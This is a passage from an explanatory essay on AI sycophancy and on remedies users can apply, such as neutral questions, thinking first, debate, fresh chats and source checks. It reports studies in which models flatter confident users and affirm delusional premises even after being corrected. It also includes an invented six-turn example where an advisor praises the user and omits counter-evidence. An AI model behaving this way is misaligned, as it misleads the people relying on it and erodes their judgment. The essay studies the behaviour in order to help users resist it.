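2. Work out what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer again while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

Without the worked examples, when the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score was equivalent to saying yes about 25 times as often after a hint towards yes as after a hint towards no. With the examples, the hint made almost no difference, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5 went against confident users even more than it already tended to. Bhalla and Gligorić tested only short answers to single questions, so they don't know whether the effect would last through a conversation.

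*The Granularity Gap* (2026), by contrast, found that a short instruction left less sycophancy than an elaborate reasoning procedure in seven of eight versions of Gemini. The instruction banned flattery and told the model not to go along with mistaken assumptions or endorse unfounded beliefs. Perhaps naming particular behaviours works better than telling a model not to be sycophantic. The kind of reasoning may also matter, because a model can use a general procedure to justify agreeing, whereas the procedure in *SWAY* makes it work out the opposite answer.

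The advisor can also show the user the opposing case. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debates lasted several rounds, but each concerned one question with a known answer, and the judges could see which quotations came from the story. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for and against a career change has no such check on its claims.

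Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that AI systems include a permanent devil's advocate, whose disagreement would force the user to decide. They argue for this on psychological grounds and do not test it on people. They also warn that the debate may not be real if the opponents are too alike.

Even a real debate can mislead if the two sides look equally strong when the evidence favors one of them. In the number puzzle, random examples helped about twice as many people as did sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. A fair sample of the evidence may therefore help more than a good argument for the other side.

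### Making the user think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to stop themselves acting on a first impression. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried several of them on 199 people who made decisions with help from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its recommendation, for example, and others had to wait for it. Participants given a forcing function followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the AI's advice with an explanation. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. People who dislike using an advisor may switch to one that simply agrees with them.

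In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six versions of a chatbot, each of which added a different obstacle to every turn. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, another replied only with questions, and a third blurred its replies unless the user held down four keys at once. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six made the 24 participants work harder and take longer on short writing tasks, and feel that the writing was more their own. Only some helped them remember it. Even holding down keys increased the feeling of ownership, so that feeling is poor evidence that someone has thought harder.

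Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these recent tests in *Who Thinks First?*. They gave 398 people four research summaries about the four-day week and asked them to write an essay of at least 200 words. One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group had a chatbot that acted only as a tutor at first, then offered to draft text once the person's essay contained a position and a supporting argument. The fourth group's chatbot also began as a tutor, but it started offering to draft text at times copied from the third group, regardless of how much the person had written.

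| Chatbot | Average messages sent | Share of the essay copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 47% |
| Drafting unlocked by the user's own argument | 7.7 | 27% |
| Drafting unlocked by the clock | 5.4 | 25% |

People who had to make an argument first spent longer on the essay and reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without any help. The argument-first group finished this faster than both other AI groups, so the two tasks together took no longer. They spotted flawed passages about as well as the clock group. Across all four groups, participants spotted only about half of the flawed passages.

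Committing to a position may not be what reduced the copying. The clock group copied just as little, although nearly two thirds of those whose drafting unlocked had not yet met the requirement for an argument. The ordinary chatbot never acted as a tutor, so the tutoring may explain most of the difference. Tutoring also remained the default after drafting unlocked, and fewer than half of the people who had earned the drafting mode ever used it. The essay took only one session, so the study can't show whether people would put up with such a chatbot for months.

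A user can get some of this benefit from an ordinary chatbot by working on the problem before opening it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with too little time wrote better essays when they had AI from the start, but people with enough time tended to write better ones when they worked alone first. People with enough time who got the AI late also showed less bias towards their own side than people who never had it, while making about as many arguments. So it seems sensible to think about a career change before asking the AI, but to ask about a possible emergency right away.

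### Asking without taking a side

The wording of a message can affect how far an advisor sides with the user. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements of varying certainty, then gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a 15-point scale of sycophancy, replies to the questions scored close to zero, and replies to the statements scored nearly a quarter of the scale higher. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which drew more than plain statements.

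Turning the user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the advisor not to be sycophantic. This was true whether the advisor rephrased the statement or another model did so before the advisor saw it, but using another model worked better.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so the reply is less likely to be scored as agreeing. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that neutral wording makes answers more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief, but notes that the experiments covered only single turns. In a long conversation, a view that the user reveals at turn 5 stays in the context for every later turn.

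Neutral wording also doesn't remove a false assumption. Joe Riley could have asked neutrally whether the recommended drugs make Richter's transformation worse, and the question would still have assumed that he had it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that repeatedly accepting such assumptions is a warning sign. In conversations with delusional users, models scored much lower on safety interventions after accepting the user's premises at least four turns in a row. In conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional, long runs of acceptance were associated with slightly higher scores. These are correlations, and more severe delusions might explain both the acceptance and the low scores.

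A user describing a quarrel might write an account that the other person would accept as fair, including what that person would say about her. This would give the advisor a version of the other side, which it otherwise lacks, but it is hard to do while angry. Turning her own account into a question is not enough to make it neutral. The wording experiments did not test writing a fair account, so its value is a reasonable guess.

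### Restarting and checking elsewhere

A user who notices that her advisor has become too agreeable might tell it to be honest. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested this with AI models playing users who made delusional claims. Several kinds of mid-conversation correction made the advisor disagree openly, but when the user returned to the claims, it endorsed them again within a few turns. Yet models correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation. Most of these tests used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small.

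Luthra suspects that the advisor's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, though the tests did not examine this. That suspicion is consistent with the chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied, where the chatbot's earlier messages did more than the user's to sustain its endorsement of delusions. Correction may therefore need to continue throughout the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over long conversations with an AI. Giving the AI a score for this language at every turn reduced or reversed the increase.

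A user can start a new chat. She should turn off persistent memory first, because its notes may carry over her old conclusions. She then has to supply the facts again, preferably in one message, since models lose much less accuracy that way than when facts arrive over many turns. Asking the old chat for a summary is risky because the summary may present her theory as established fact. When Allan Brooks started over with Gemini, it dismissed his theory, though the change of system may also have contributed.

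Asking a second system removes the history too, and may also avoid some of the first system's mistakes. The factual quiz gave weak support for this. If she tells the second system what the first one concluded, its opinion is no longer independent.

Checking some of the claims at their source is more independent still. Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims, three of them wrong. If the user checks five at random, her chance of finding at least one error is

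$$1-\frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}\approx 60\%.$$

Finding no errors offers only limited reassurance, because an advisor that gets a quarter of its claims wrong would still pass a check of ten random claims about 6% of the time. When one claim matters much more than the others, as the flood map did for the house by the river, the user should check that one first and use random checks for the rest.

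This calculation assumes that she recognises an error when she sees one, which Riley failed to do when he read the papers. Even perfect checking won't reveal what the advisor left out. That is why, in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, an advisor that never lied could still mislead the user.

People may also fail to look outside the chat. In the quiz studied by Liu and colleagues, only people who accepted many errors habitually hesitated and then asked the chatbot again. A rule such as "if I hesitate, I leave the chat and look it up" might help, though following it over hundreds of turns would take effort.

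### Should the advisor see what the user thinks?

Two of these remedies conflict. Users can protect themselves from simply adopting the advisor's view by writing down their own, but showing it to the advisor invites sycophancy. One of Chen and Gero's designs has this problem because the chatbot reads the user's draft answer and builds on it.

An advisor's agreement is weaker evidence if hearing the user's view first makes it more likely to agree. Suppose a user is 70% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and an advisor that doesn't know her view is right 80% of the time, whether or not she is right. If it agrees with her, her odds rise fourfold and her confidence should rise to 90%. But suppose she states her view first, and this makes the advisor agree regardless of its own judgment half the time. It will then agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when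 she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.5, which should raise her confidence to 78%. When she is wrong, it will tell her so only 40% of the time instead of 80%.

She could avoid this by writing down her view before the conversation and keeping it private. She could then also see how far her view had moved and ask what evidence had moved it. But an advisor can't find a mistake in reasoning it hasn't seen. The man with the theory of prices would not have learned that he had assumed his conclusion if he hadn't shown the advisor his argument.

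Revealing her view late keeps that benefit. By then the advisor has already given its first answer, and it may stick to that answer because it tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. But that is a guess, and many models in the 25-turn tests gave way when the user kept pushing. She should therefore present the argument once, ask for its weakest step, and argue with the answer only if she has new evidence. Pretending that the view is somebody else's probably won't help much, since sycophancy fell only slightly when Dubois and colleagues changed "I believe" to "the user believes".

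Her third option is to give her evidence without her opinion. In tests by Ma and colleagues, models corrected their wrong answers 7 to 15 percentage points less often when a helpful note began with "I think". A user who presents evidence as her opinion may therefore benefit less from it and get more flattery. But her choice of facts can also reveal what she thinks. If she lists six complaints about her manager and nothing good, the advisor can easily guess her opinion, so she should include the facts she would least like to mention.

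The user can write down her view and her confidence in it, then give the advisor the evidence without her view, and show it her reasoning only after it has answered. Each step has some support on its own, but the order is a reasoned guess that would be easy to test.

### One decision, discussed twice

The woman with the job offer is 55% sure that the new job would suit her better. It pays £4,000 more, and she feels her current manager ignores her, but the last two people who held it left within a year. This invented conversation shows how six turns might commonly go.

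She first says she thinks she should leave, and the advisor praises her for knowing her worth and lists the benefits. She then mentions the two people who left, adding that the interviewer said they were a poor fit. The advisor accepts this and calls the interviewer's openness a good sign. At the third turn she asks whether she is being naive, and it says that asking shows she isn't. At the fourth she says her sister thinks the move is a mistake, and the advisor replies that relatives often fear change. At the fifth it summarises seven arguments in favour and two against. Most of the seven are things she said herself, and neither argument against mentions the people who left. Finally she asks how confident it is, and it says the job sounds like an excellent fit, by which point she is 95% sure.

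With the remedies, she first writes "55%, mainly because of my manager" in a notebook and leaves the advisor out of it. The conversation might then go like this:

1. She describes both jobs in similar detail, including the departures, and asks which would suit her better and what else she needs to know. Experiments support asking instead of stating a view, though only for single turns. Experiments on thinking first support the notebook less directly, since most of them concerned essays or short decisions.
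2. The advisor asks who told her why the two people left, and whether she has raised the problem with her manager. She realises that her only source is an interviewer who needs to fill the post. The Fitbit trial supports asking for facts first, but in medicine, not careers.
3. It separates what she knows, such as the salary, from what the interviewer said, and adds that it has no information of its own about either employer. It says that it isn't sure which job would suit her. The experiment on medical questions supports saying this in the first person. Labelling the evidence by source is a reasoned guess.
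4. She asks for the strongest case for each job. The case for staying is that two departures in a year may point to a problem with the job itself. The debate experiment gives this some support, but its debaters had a text to quote from and the advisor has only her account.
5. She leaves the chat and writes to one of the people who left, who replies that the workload doubled after a month and nobody would discuss it. When she returns, she reports this as evidence, without saying what she makes of it. The advisor suggests that she would be about three times as likely to hear such a story if the job would suit her badly, which lowers her 55% to about 29%. The arithmetic is sound, but the "three times" is a guess that she should question.
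6. She starts a new chat with memory off, gives it all the facts in one message and asks the same question. After it answers, she shows it her reasoning and asks for the weakest step. It points out that she has heard from only one of the two people who left. Luthra's small tests and the chat logs give some support for starting afresh, while revealing her reasoning late is a guess.

She writes to the other one and asks the company for another week to decide.
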